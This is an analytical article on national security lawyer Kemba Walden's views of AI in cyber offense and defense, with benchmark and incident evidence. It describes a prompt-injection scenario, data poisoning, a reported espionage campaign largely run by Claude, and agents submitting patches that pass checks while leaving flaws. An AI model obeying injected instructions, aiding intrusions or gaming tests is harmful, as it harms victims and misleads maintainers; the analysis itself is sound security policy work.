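# Kemba Walden on artificial intelligence in cyber attack and defense

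## Walden's office and her remarks on AI in 2023

Kemba Walden is an American national security lawyer who ran the White House's cybersecurity office for most of 2023 and has since written and spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) in cyber attack and defense. She spent years as a lawyer at the Department of Homeland Security, then joined Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit. There she launched a program against ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), according to the host's introduction in *The Biden-Harris Administration’s National Cybersecurity Strategy*, a transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Senior Leadership* (2022) introduced her as the office's first principal deputy director. She became acting director when the first director,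 Chris Inglis, left on 15 February 2023, MeriTalk reported. She was the first Black person and the first woman to lead the office, as Nextgov's *Exit interview* (2024) noted. She stepped down on 17 November 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' weekly review (CFR, 2023). She later became president of the Paladin Global Institute, a think tank, and signed her April 2026 article *Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI can hack nearly anything and we aren’t ready* with that title. Paladin Capital Group, the investment firm that founded the institute, invests in cybersecurity companies, so it gains from much of what she recommends.

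The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Congress created in 2021, advises the president on cybersecurity policy and strategy. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2023), Walden told an audience in August 2023 that the office had about 78 staff, whereas the White House had previously had ten or twelve people working on cybersecurity. During her time there, the office's main work was the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 and its implementation plan. Her public remarks on AI as acting director draw heavily on that strategy.

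### The two shifts

At the strategy's launch, Walden complained that American policy had pushed responsibility for security onto individuals and local institutions. According to the CSIS transcript, she said officials asked her mother and her children to watch out for malicious links and expected school districts to hold off transnational criminals largely alone. "This isn't just unfair, it's ineffective," she said. The first of the strategy's two shifts moves that burden to the organizations most able to carry it, including cloud providers, software developers, hardware makers and the federal government. As an example of misplaced responsibility, she cited the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, in which a criminal group disrupted a major fuel line. She was struck that it came down to a single vulnerability and a single engineer.

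The second shift concerns incentives. Companies usually have commercial reasons to choose a quick patch over a sturdier redesign, and Walden wanted government to change those reasons. She said that perfecting the current methods of defense would mean "at best" that the country was "losing more slowly".

The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) proposed several tools for this: federal purchasing rules, conditions on grants, security labels for connected devices and, most ambitiously, legal liability for makers of insecure software. Under the liability proposal, Congress would stop software companies with market power from disclaiming all responsibility by contract and would set higher standards of care for certain high-risk uses. A "safe harbor" would shield companies that followed good development practices, initially drawn from guidance by the National Institute of Standards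 and Technology (NIST).

The proposal is based on the principle of secure by design, which says that makers should build security into a product from the start rather than leave users to add it later. At the launch, Walden summarized the principle as "baked in, not bolted on". The strategy listed practices to end, such as shipping software with unsafe default settings, flaws known to the vendor, or third-party components of unknown origin.

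The principle had little legal force outside government contracts and a few regulated industries. In April 2023, Walden told reporters at the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering in San Francisco, "I don't think we're ready for a software liability regime", and called it a long-term project that might not need a new law. SC Media's *Kemba Walden dishes on the Office of the National Cyber Director’s big* (2023) reported the remark and added that the administration had planned the strategy to last ten years.

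### "Agnostic to emerging technologies"

The same reporters asked Walden about AI, about five months after ChatGPT's release. "We're beginning to develop some guardrails on AI," she told them, according to a blog's copy of a Washington Post newsletter, The Cybersecurity 202's *U.S. officials say AI will be a big cyberthreat* (2023). She pointed to the part of the strategy that makes organizations responsible for protecting the personal data they collect. Other officials in the newsletter were much more emphatic. Jen Easterly, who ran the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, ranked AI with China as an era-defining challenge. AI seems to have been a side topic for Walden that week. The White House's *Readout of Acting National Cyber Director Kemba Walden’s Travel to California* (2023) covers space systems, software liability and the port of Long Beach, and does not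 mention AI.

Walden gave her fullest known account of AI and cybersecurity while in office on 7 June 2023, at the Amazon Web Services Summit in Washington. She said ONCD had built the strategy "to be agnostic to emerging technologies", according to Nextgov's *White House cyber strategy can help mitigate AI dangers, official says*. She asked which elements of cybersecurity would let people "leverage the power of generative AI safely" (generative AI produces new text, images or code from patterns learned in data), and began her answer with data: "We need to think about how we analyze data while protecting it." The reporter explained that AI systems learn from data, so rules that protect data also help to make AI safer. The reporter also paraphrased Walden as saying that secure by design could improve the algorithms inside an AI system, with market incentives pushing companies toward it. She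 said the aim was an ecosystem that is secure and resilient whatever the adversary or the threat, and "regardless of the technology that day". She also wanted the government to raise baseline security requirements.

In the same conversation, Walden also wondered how to teach computational mathematics in schools so that her seven-year-old could "deal with and manipulate generative AI in 10 years", MeriTalk reported. She thought investing in people might matter more than investing in technology.

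Her claim that the strategy is neutral is a little too strong. The strategy has separate objectives for internet-connected devices, for encryption that can withstand quantum computers and for clean-energy equipment, but none for AI. It mentions AI in a few places, as a subject for federal security research and as a source of risk, because AI systems can act "in ways unexpected to even their own creators". She could fairly say that the strategy contained no rules made for AI and that the general rules would apply to AI anyway.

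The strategy's measures would work for many AI risks. Much of an AI product is ordinary software, with user accounts, databases, code libraries and rented servers, and attackers can get in through any of these. If a company left a language model's chat logs open to the internet, liability for careless software would apply unchanged. The plan to make cloud providers spot and report criminals who rent American servers would also apply, whether the criminals use the servers to send spam or to run a model. Shifting the security burden from users to large companies arguably suits AI better than it suits most software, because a small number of large companies build the leading models and hardly any user can inspect one.

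The argument from data is weaker. The White House strategy's objective on data concerns personal information. The administration backed legal limits on how organizations collect, use, transfer and keep it, and national requirements to secure it. Such limits would reduce the harm when a model's training data leaks. They would do little about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from to make the system misbehave later. The poisoned material may be public web pages or sample code without personal information, and secrecy rules do not address tampering.

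Prompt injection is harder still for technology-neutral rules to address. An attacker hides instructions in an AI system's input to make it do something its operator did not intend. For example, a hospital might use an AI assistant to summarize incoming email and give it permission to read patient records and send mail. A stranger could then send a message telling the assistant to forward the records. If it obeys, the hospital has suffered a data breach even though no password was compromised and the code contained no conventional bug. A privacy law would hold somebody responsible for the breach, but it would not specify how the hospital or the developer should prevent the next one.

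There is also no standard repair that a regulator could require. Apostol Vassilev, who supervises AI security research at NIST, argued in Fortune (2026) that no finite set of guardrails holds against every adversarial prompt, so the security of AI systems "is not a static problem". A conventional software flaw usually has a patch, and a court can ask whether the vendor shipped it. If the flaw is in how a model responds to hostile text, the court would first have to decide what a careful developer does when no known precaution stops every attack.

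People were making this objection before Walden spoke. In the same week as her RSA remarks, Senator Mark Warner wrote to AI companies that AI raised security concerns "distinct from traditional software vulnerabilities", and gave data tampering as an example. The report of a Stanford and Georgetown workshop, shared by Schneier (2023) in *April 2023 Archives*, came closer to her position. It recommended that developers and users bring AI security into their existing cybersecurity programs, but the workshop's organizers also concluded that knowledge of how to secure AI systems lagged far behind.

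Walden could have replied that the strategy's drafters accepted that even the best programs cannot prevent all vulnerabilities, and asked only for reasonable precautions. They wanted the safe harbor to change as new tools appeared, and they put AI on the research list. The neutral approach therefore leaves room for AI-specific standards, and it ages better than a text written around the chatbots of early 2023 would have. But somebody still has to write those standards. Neutral rules can settle who must act, but the harder question for AI models in 2023 was what those people should do.

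### Las Vegas and the autumn speeches

Two months later Walden spoke at Black Hat and DEF CON, the two big hacker conferences in Las Vegas. *Postcards from Hacker Summer Camp 2023* (Brumfield, 2023) describes AI as the main theme of both. Jeff Moss, who founded both events, opened Black Hat by saying he was "completely burned out on the topic". The Pentagon's research agency announced its AI Cyber Challenge there, a contest to build AI systems that defend software. At DEF CON, hackers took part in a federally backed search for flaws in language models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others.

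Walden's Black Hat keynote on 10 August was a conversation with Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University. The advance program from Black Hat (2023) listed its subject as the cybersecurity strategy and the workforce, and reporters covered those topics. The longest account is by Gately (2023), in *Black Hat USA Day 2*. Walden told the audience that her children play Minecraft on her computer and could click on something that "could literally cause a national security problem", and that producers, cloud companies and government should "buy down" such risks for everyone else. She did not expect anyone to reach zero risk, so she supported spending on resilience, meaning short outages and fast recovery. She saw the hundreds of thousands of unfilled security jobs as both a national security problem and an economic opportunity for people with the right talent.

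The next day she talked with Moss on stage at DEF CON. *Walden emphasizes ‘thoughtful’ regulation, amplifies federal message on cyber workforce building* (Mitchell, 2023) quotes her as saying, "There are a lot of tools and regulation is another tool." She wanted officials to use regulation flexibly and together with the industries concerned.

None of these accounts quotes her on AI, but that is weak evidence that she didn't discuss it. The DEF CON session alone ran for 45 minutes, according to InfoconDB's *Fireside Chat with the National Cyber Director Kemba Walden* (2023), and the reporters reported only a few sentences of it. Her office's list of postings on the White House site from April to October 2023 includes no transcript of either talk. A question about AI would have been quite natural at those conferences that year, with Moss as the interviewer.

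Walden's prepared texts for two speeches that autumn survive on the White House site. She addressed a Homeland Security conference for the Western Hemisphere on 27 September and a symposium of the Organization of American States in the Bahamas on 19 October. Neither text mentions AI, though she may have departed from the script. In September she defined secure by design much as she had in March, as security that is "intrinsically baked in, not tacked on as an afterthought". The closest she came to AI, in both texts, was a general warning that designers and users can abuse technology to "manipulate, oppress, or disinform communities".

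The warning matches Walden's earlier remark at Black Hat, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, that "technology is agnostic of values" and that the people who develop and use it put the values in. If that is right, a government can aim its rules at people and companies and worry less about which technology they use. But this view fits poorly with the strategy's remark about AI systems that surprise their creators, because when a system does something that neither its designer nor its user wanted, their values do not explain much of its behavior.

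Two senators had meanwhile put the question to her directly. John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, wrote to Walden on 7 September 2023 to ask how the government could keep generative AI from "being used to carry out sophisticated cybersecurity attacks". Their letter, on the U.S. Senate website, has six numbered questions, three of them with several parts. They wanted to know:

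- how defenders of critical infrastructure could use AI, and whether generative AI could help manufacturers make software secure by design;
- whether cybercrime had risen because of AI models that criminals had adapted since open-source language models became available;
- how ONCD was tracking AI-enabled attacks, what victims should do, and whether the office was planning help for state and local governments;
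- how the strategy dealt with the risks of generative AI;
- what developers could do in training, testing and deployment to stop their systems from facilitating attacks;
- whether the government was building partnerships with industry, universities and local authorities.

The fourth question bore directly on her June argument, because the senators also asked, "Are additions or changes needed to keep pace with this rapidly developing technology?" A full answer would have shown whether Walden thought neutral rules were enough or only a start. No reply seems to be public. In July she had withdrawn from consideration for the permanent job, and she left office ten weeks after the date on the letter. In December 2025 another pair of senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), wrote to a later director, Sean Cairncross, about AI-enabled attacks. By then they could cite Anthropic's report that Chinese state-sponsored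 hackers had used its AI to run a campaign against 30 organizations, largely without human help.

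## How AI helps attackers

Walden made her fullest argument about AI and attackers in *How we enhance cybersecurity defences before the attackers in an AGI world*, an article published on the World Economic Forum's website in October 2025, a month before Anthropic published that report. She wrote it with Chua Kuan Seah, deputy chief executive of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, and Dawn Song, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. The three do not say who contributed what, so readers can't attribute any particular sentence to her.

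Most of the article concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as highly autonomous AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as humans. They expect AGI to start actions, pursue goals and keep operations going without direct supervision. They say the AI tools of 2025, by contrast, respond "only when prompted". They distinguish AGI from superintelligence, which would far exceed people at any cognitive task. They admit that AGI is "more of a moving target than a settled definition", and they discuss what will happen "if it emerges".

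### The argument

Their case that AI favors attackers has five premises:

1. Attackers "only need to succeed once", while defenders must guard every weak point all the time.
2. Advanced AI models have already widened this advantage.
3. AGI could run whole campaigns, learning and adjusting in real time, with no human attacker at the keyboard.
4. AGI could link reconnaissance, the discovery of vulnerabilities and the development of exploits (working ways to abuse those flaws), so that operations that once took weeks take hours.
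5. AGI could make thousands of cheap attempts until one of them works.

The authors make only one claim about AI that existed when they wrote, that it has already widened the gap, and they cite no incident or figure to support it. Their claims about campaigns, speed and cheap attempts are predictions about AGI, which they hedge with "could". As an example of a campaign, they imagine a data breach timed to coincide with disinformation and supply chain disruptions, to put leaders under pressure from several directions at once. They don't think attackers are bound to win, since they expect AGI to speed up patching as well.

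None of the predictions clearly requires AGI. A system that probes networks all day has to be good with software, cheap to run and able to work for hours without supervision, but it doesn't have to match people at most cognitive tasks. If a narrower system is enough, the predictions could come true well before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived, and defenders who waited for AGI would prepare too late.

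### A thousand cheap attempts

Walden and her co-authors worry about the advantage attackers gain from repeated attempts, but they don't quantify it. As an illustration, if each attempt to break into an organization independently succeeds with probability 0.001, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the defender halves each attempt's probability of success to 0.0005, the attacker's chance drops to 39%.

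The attacker can cancel that improvement by trying more often. At the lower probability, 10,000 attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success. Lohn (2025) argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that if AI allows more attacks in the same time, defenders must make each one less likely to succeed to keep the rate of intrusions from rising.

However, real attempts are not independent, because attempts against one organization involve the same software and staff and often come from the same tool. Suppose one target in ten has a flaw that the tool can use, and each attempt on such a target succeeds 1% of the time, while attempts on the other nine always fail. The average probability per attempt is still 0.001, but 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen target have only about a 10% chance of at least one success, because nine targets in ten don't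 have the flaw.

Defenders also learn from failed attempts. Lohn notes that an attacker who tries more often is more likely to be discovered, and that defenders can sometimes trace an attack to its source and disrupt the equipment behind it. If each attempt in the original example also carries a 0.2% chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good, the chance of a break-in over 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 32%, and more attempts cannot raise it above one in three.

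The premise is stronger when the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. A criminal who wants a ransom loses little by giving up on a well-defended hospital and moving on to a badly defended one. A shared flaw helps this attacker, because one discovery gives access to many organizations that use the same product. In one such case, Amazon's threat researchers reported that a single actor used AI tools in a campaign that compromised more than 600 Fortinet firewall devices worldwide in five weeks (Security Boulevard, 2026). Without the number of failed attempts, we can't calculate a success rate, but the case shows how far one actor could reach with existing AI.

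### What an intruder has to get past

The claim that attackers need to succeed only once is much older than modern AI, and security researchers have long disputed it. An intruder who gets in still has to install software, move through the network and take data out, all without being detected. On this view, the defender needs to detect the intruder at only one of these steps.

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed the literature on the offense-defense balance, or whether attacking is easier than defending. Lohn collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI would change each. Lohn also shows that two opposing slogans on the list are compatible. An attacker must defeat every defense within a single campaign, but can run many campaigns and needs only one to work.

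The later steps protect a defender less when the intruder is better at each one. Suppose an intruder must pass five independent checks and has an even chance at each. Only about 3% of campaigns get through. If AI raises the chance at each check to 80%, about 33% get through, roughly ten times as many. The objection therefore weakens the argument from sheer numbers, but it is weaker if AI makes attackers more skillful. The same arithmetic applies to defenders who use AI to improve their checks. Some targets also have hardly any later steps. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw in web servers that exposed other users' private information directly, with few further defenses in the way.

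Lohn also considers a case in which the attacker's AI is much weaker than the defender's. The defender's system finds and fixes a million likely weaknesses, while the attacker's finds only a thousand. The attacker still has a way in unless the defender's million include all of that thousand. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much the two sets overlap, which Walden and her co-authors do not discuss.

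Their forecast that weeks will shrink to hours has a different problem. A campaign's stages often depend on one another, so, as Lohn points out, one slow stage keeps the whole campaign slow. If intruders spend five days of a twenty-day operation waiting for an administrator to log in, faster exploit writing cannot bring the total below five days. Attackers may also go slowly on purpose to avoid triggering alarms. But Lohn expects AI to speed up some slow tasks, including finding vulnerabilities. The review concludes that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer on whether AI will favor offense or defense, and Lohn calls its individual assessments preliminary.

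### Phishing and malware

Walden does not seem to have said in public between 2023 and 2026 that AI makes phishing worse, though people often give it as the first example of how AI helps attackers. Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Her *Written Testimony of Kemba Walden* (2025), for a House committee, lists phishing, social engineering and malware as ways to steal credentials, without linking them to AI. The World Economic Forum article gives "a phishing email or a piece of malicious code" as an example of the single incidents that organizations worried about in the past. SiliconANGLE's *Report from Black Hat* (2023) quotes Fredrik Heiding, a Harvard researcher, as saying that language models had made effective phishing emails "super easy" to create, but it quotes Walden only on security training for open-source developers.

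Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) supports the claim, reporting click-through rates as high as 54% for phishing with AI, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Microsoft sells security products, however, and it compares a peak rate with a typical one. A click also doesn't always lead to a breach. But even a much smaller gain would matter, because attackers already make many cheap phishing attempts, and using AI to improve them requires nothing like AGI.

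Attackers may have had little reason to build malware with AI. Axios' *Malware's AI time bomb* (2025) reported that hackers already had the AI tools to build adaptable, destructive malware, but could leave them unused as long as phishing, scams and ransomware kept working. James White of CalypsoAI, an AI security company, told Axios that attackers were holding back. If so, defenders can't infer much about what attackers could do from a low number of advanced attacks.

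Writing in her own name in April 2026, Walden argued that Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected partners, "autonomously builds and chains exploits", combining several flaws in one attack. She cited an 83% success rate at creating an exploit on the first attempt and called AI a "threat multiplier". That rate is weak evidence of how often an intruder would get past a working organization's defenses. Still, Walden was now describing an existing product as able to link vulnerability discovery and exploit development, which she and her co-authors had presented six months earlier as something AGI could do.

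### The predictions and the events

By the time the World Economic Forum article appeared, there had already been a real attack to compare with the predictions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Chinese hackers used Anthropic's Claude model against roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. Humans chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

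The operation largely matched the prediction that AI would link the stages of an attack, and it did not require AGI. The evidence partly supports the prediction about speed. Anthropic wrote that the model surveyed its targets' systems in a fraction of the time a human team would have needed, but did not say how long a whole intrusion took. At its peak the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. The company first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error a day later. These requests were steps in campaigns against about thirty targets rather than thousands of separate attempts.

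The model's output also sometimes included made-up credentials or presented public information as secret, and Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic caught the attackers because they were using its model. Attackers who run a model on their own machines would not face that check. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company recommends the same models to defenders.

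Less than a year later, security researchers described an attack in which AI played a larger role. On the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *JADEPUFFER* (2026), guests discussed one of the first documented cases of a language model carrying out a ransomware operation from beginning to end, though a human attacker directed it.

Officials' warnings had meanwhile become more urgent. On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned that frontier AI would transform attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They said AI was lowering barriers for attackers and shortening the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its exploitation. Walden and her co-authors had predicted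 similar effects from AGI, but the agencies were writing about frontier models and did not mention AGI.

The warning offers little evidence. CyberScoop noted that the agencies cited no secret or classified sources for their timeline. The agencies also gave no way to check later whether they had been right. Their practical advice was mostly to limit access, install patches faster, replace unsupported systems and prepare for incidents, actions they acknowledged "are not new".

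### Simple attacks

In September 2026 several officials and executives argued that attention to AI could distract organizations from such basics. At a conference in Washington, Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's Cyber Division said that "the same things that would have prevented the attacks of yesterday" would prevent attacks over the next 18 months. Geller (2026), in *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*, wrote that the speakers still considered simple attacks far more consequential than anything AI was doing. Nine days later Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, similarly cited experts who thought established security controls could largely contain the risk.

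Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, was less calm. In August he had said that "we likely won't have time to pick up the pieces", according to Claims Journal (2026). He wanted organizations to act before they were attacked.

Bilnoski's point about which defenses work could be right even if AI makes attacks much more common. Experts quoted in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) said that AI was reducing the time and expertise hackers needed to understand specialized equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, but was not fundamentally changing how they break into utilities. A water company with an old, exposed system would then need the same repair as before, but more people could attack it in the meantime. This fits Walden's concern in April about water and power systems run by under-resourced local agencies.

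The two views conflict more directly over flaws that nobody has found. Strong passwords and prompt patching do not fix a flaw that the defender does not know about, although layered defenses can limit the damage. In November 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote that AI could help attackers exploit weaknesses "faster than many organizations can respond". Greig and Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*, reported that the senators cited recent cases of people using AI to discover obscure bugs and to power intrusions in Japan.

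Comparing the harm from AI-enabled and simple attacks is harder than the speakers in September made it sound. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack resulted from new AI capabilities or conventional methods (CNAS, 2026). The categories also overlap. If a criminal uses a language model to write a phishing email and an employee gives up a password, investigators may well record the attack as a simple one.

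## AI as a tool for defenders

On 22 January 2025, nine months before the World Economic Forum article, Walden testified at a House Homeland Security Committee hearing on global cyber threats. In her written statement, Walden (2025) said that AI was already helping defenders to identify threats and new vulnerabilities faster and to "scale cyber talent", which presumably means getting more work out of scarce specialists. She gave no examples or figures. She also said that some of her recommendations came from the Aspen Institute's U.S. Cybersecurity Group, which she co-chaired, so the wording may not all be hers.

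She also warned that adversaries find openings "in the seams" where organizations join new technologies to old IT systems. For example, a hospital might connect a new AI scheduling tool to a patient database too old to limit what each connected program can read, so anyone who breaks into the tool could read every record. Elsewhere in the testimony, she urged the government and infrastructure operators to eliminate "tech debt" by listing their outdated and unsupported systems and modernizing them, partly by moving to the cloud.

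### Three requests to Congress

Walden wanted federal support for three kinds of work on AI. The first was pilot projects in which government and companies would test AI for security in critical infrastructure sectors. For example, a pilot at a few water utilities could show whether an AI tool works with their pumps and controllers before hundreds of other utilities buy it. Cybersecurity companies of the kind Paladin invests in would be natural partners.

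She also asked for large labeled datasets for research on cyber defense. The labels show whether each record of network activity was part of an attack, so researchers can use them to train a detection system and count the attacks it misses. Companies hold most of the raw data and have good reasons not to publish it, since it can reveal their customers' data and the companies' own weaknesses, so there is a plausible case for publicly funding these datasets.

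Walden's last request was for research on how people and AI should work together to analyze threats and respond to incidents. Later evidence supports this request. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research co-written by NIST staff, rated the evidence for intrusion detection with language models as weak. One vendor reported 80% precision over 120 days of real use, meaning that about one alert in five was false. In a separate test, AI triage missed at least 40% of the attack alerts in one scenario. Analysts who rely on such a tool will miss attacks unless they recheck all of its results, in which case it saves them no time.

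### Is AI better at patching than at exploiting?

Walden and colleagues went further in the October 2025 article, writing that "studies show" AI systems are often better at defensive tasks such as patching than at developing exploits. They expected AGI to take over routine triage and repair, scan continuously for badly configured systems and simulate fixes. They wrote that patching cycles that last months "might be cut to days". But they thought the outcome would depend on whether defenders adopted the technology faster than attackers, and that bureaucracy, legacy processes and risk aversion were holding defenders back.

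They named no studies, but *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a likely candidate because Dawn Song also co-authored it. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. They gave eight AI agents up to three attempts at each task. In the exploit task, an agent received a description of a flaw and had to write a working attack. In the patch task, it had to change the code so that a prepared attack failed while the software still passed its health checks.

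The three commercial coding agents were much better at patching flaws than exploiting them. OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3-high model patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5%. Of the five agents that the researchers built themselves, three exploited more flaws than they patched and two did the reverse. Their agent using the same o3-high model patched only 35%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial agents' tools for reading and editing code helped more with patches than with attacks. The Codex agents also refused some requests on safety grounds (14.1% with o3-high), which may have lowered their exploit scores, and a criminal using a less restricted model would face fewer refusals.

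"Often better" was a fair description of the commercial agents in 2025, but their advantage came largely from their tools. By 2026 that advantage was much less reliable. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested three newer systems on 209 publicly known memory flaws, and two of the three exploited more flaws than they patched.

| Study | AI system | Exploited | Patched |
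|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 40 flaws | Codex CLI, o3-high | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| | Codex CLI, o4-mini | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| | Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| | Researchers' agent, Claude 3.7 | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| | Researchers' agent, o3-high | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Heldt and colleagues, 209 flaws | OpenCode, GPT-5.5 | 96.2% | 85.2% |
| | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 79.9% | 57.4% |
| | OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.0% | 83.7% |

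The two halves of the table are not directly comparable. In the 2026 test, an attack only had to reproduce the observable signs of the flaw, such as a crash, which can be much easier than breaking into a working system. Still, the gap changed direction because the attacks got better. Within that test, GPT-5.5 patched 178 flaws and GPT-5.3-Codex patched 175, but GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more.

Heldt and colleagues also built five test environments around flaws with no public advisory or fix, so that models could not recall the answer. Across seven AI systems, repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores in three. Four of the systems, including one that used Anthropic's Opus 5, scored higher at attacking than at repair. GPT-6 Sol, which the researchers ran separately, did slightly better at repair, but its lead came from a single environment. Separate cryptographic tasks favored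 repair. The environments were few, and the researchers chose them because they knew the software well, so the results can't settle which side AI helps more, but they do show that nobody can assume an advantage in patching.

### What counts as a patch

A patch that stops one known attack may leave the flaw in place. Heldt and colleagues found that after a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals. In another experiment, an attacking agent that could read each fix and respond to it won 115 of 117 rounds, though rounds in which the repair broke the software also counted as wins for the attacker.

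*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 tasks in the programming languages C and C++. The three best agents passed more than 97% of the tasks when the only test was whether the original crash had stopped. When the researchers tried further crashing inputs, the pass rates fell to between 75% and 82%. When they also required the software to keep behaving correctly, the three agents solved about half the tasks.

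One of their examples shows how an agent can pass the simple test. A mistake in the compiler of mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, sometimes caused a crash when the program ran. The agent added a check where the crash happened. This stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still made the mistake, and similar code could still trigger the flaw or silently produce wrong results.

This casts some doubt on the 90% patch rates from 2025. Zhang and colleagues ran health checks as well as the original attack, so they probably caught some bad patches, but they acknowledged that their checks could miss an incomplete fix. Exploits are easier to judge than patches because the attacker can see whether one worked.

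### DARPA's contest

The largest public trial of automated patching was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced at Black Hat in 2023. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Without human help, their systems had to find and repair flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of real open-source code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about $152 per task. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize.

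Some press reports give lower rates, with 77% of planted flaws found and 61% patched. These figures come from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, which counted 70 planted flaws, a total the organizers later corrected to 63. The percentages combine the results of all seven teams, so no single system did this well.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for them, all for Java programs. According to the presentation, the teams patched none of the six real flaws in C, a language in which much of the world's older infrastructure software is written. The software's own maintainers found and fixed one of those six in parallel. Shen and colleagues cite a later study in which between 16% and 38% of patches from Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code passed every automatic check but were wrong. Even so, the contest supports the claim that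 AI can cut the time needed to write a patch from weeks to under an hour, at least for some flaws. It did not test how long people take to install patches.

### The exposure window

Installing patches matters because attackers can use a flaw until the patch is in place. Suppose that after a flaw becomes known, an organization takes 60 days to install the patch and attackers take 30 days to build an exploit. The organization's systems are exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the exploit time to 1 day, exposure rises to 59 days, but if it also cuts patching to 5 days, exposure falls to 4 days.

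These numbers support the argument Walden and her co-authors make. Attackers gain a great deal if only they speed up, and if both sides speed up, the defender ends better off than at the start. But the defender's gain assumes that AI shortens the whole 60 days. If the vendor spends 10 of those days writing the patch and the organization spends the other 50 testing and installing it, AI that only cuts the writing to an hour still leaves a total of about 50 days. If attackers have an exploit after one day, the systems are exposed for about 49 days.

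Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview built browser exploits from public patches within hours. An organization that is slow to install fixes gains little when vendors write them faster, and may be at greater risk once they are published.

### Finding faster than fixing

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 flaws newly published in public records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few of these records list the tool that found the flaw, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

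Repairs did not speed up to match. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, the median time from report to released fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Maintainers, many of whom work on open-source software in their spare time, had fixed only 165 of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic reported to them directly, about 5%. Some of those reports were recent, and maintainers were already leaving most bulk reports unfixed before language models arrived, but more reports still lengthen the queue.

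Some organizations did much better. Chrome's developers fixed flaws credited to AI systems in a median of 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general. Three vendors that used AI to scan their own code reported shipping many times more fixes than before. In these cases, the people who find a flaw can often report it directly to the code's owners, which is good evidence for adoption by software makers.

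Customers still have to install the fixes that makers release. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon finding that organizations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, and suggest that the critical delay may now be in deploying fixes. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited has stayed at 2 to 5 days since 2022. This may be because attackers are not yet using AI widely, or because official lists do not capture what they do with it. Either way, the records do not show the sudden increase in exposure that the illustration allows for.

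### Testing and old equipment

Senators Cantwell and Rounds wrote in their November 2026 letter that even when a fix is available, testing and installing it across connected systems "can take weeks or months" and may disrupt essential services. Greig and Smalley reported an apparent example from the same week. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked outages at banks, technology companies and airlines to a rush to patch flaws that AI scanners had found, and said some systems were "not coming back as expected".

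If Clayton was right, some of the risk aversion that Walden and her co-authors criticized is sensible, because a bad patch can do the same damage a bank fears from an attacker. AI could shorten the testing, for instance by running a patch against a copy of the bank's systems, but Shen and colleagues' results suggest that automated checks still miss too much for a bank to rely on them alone.

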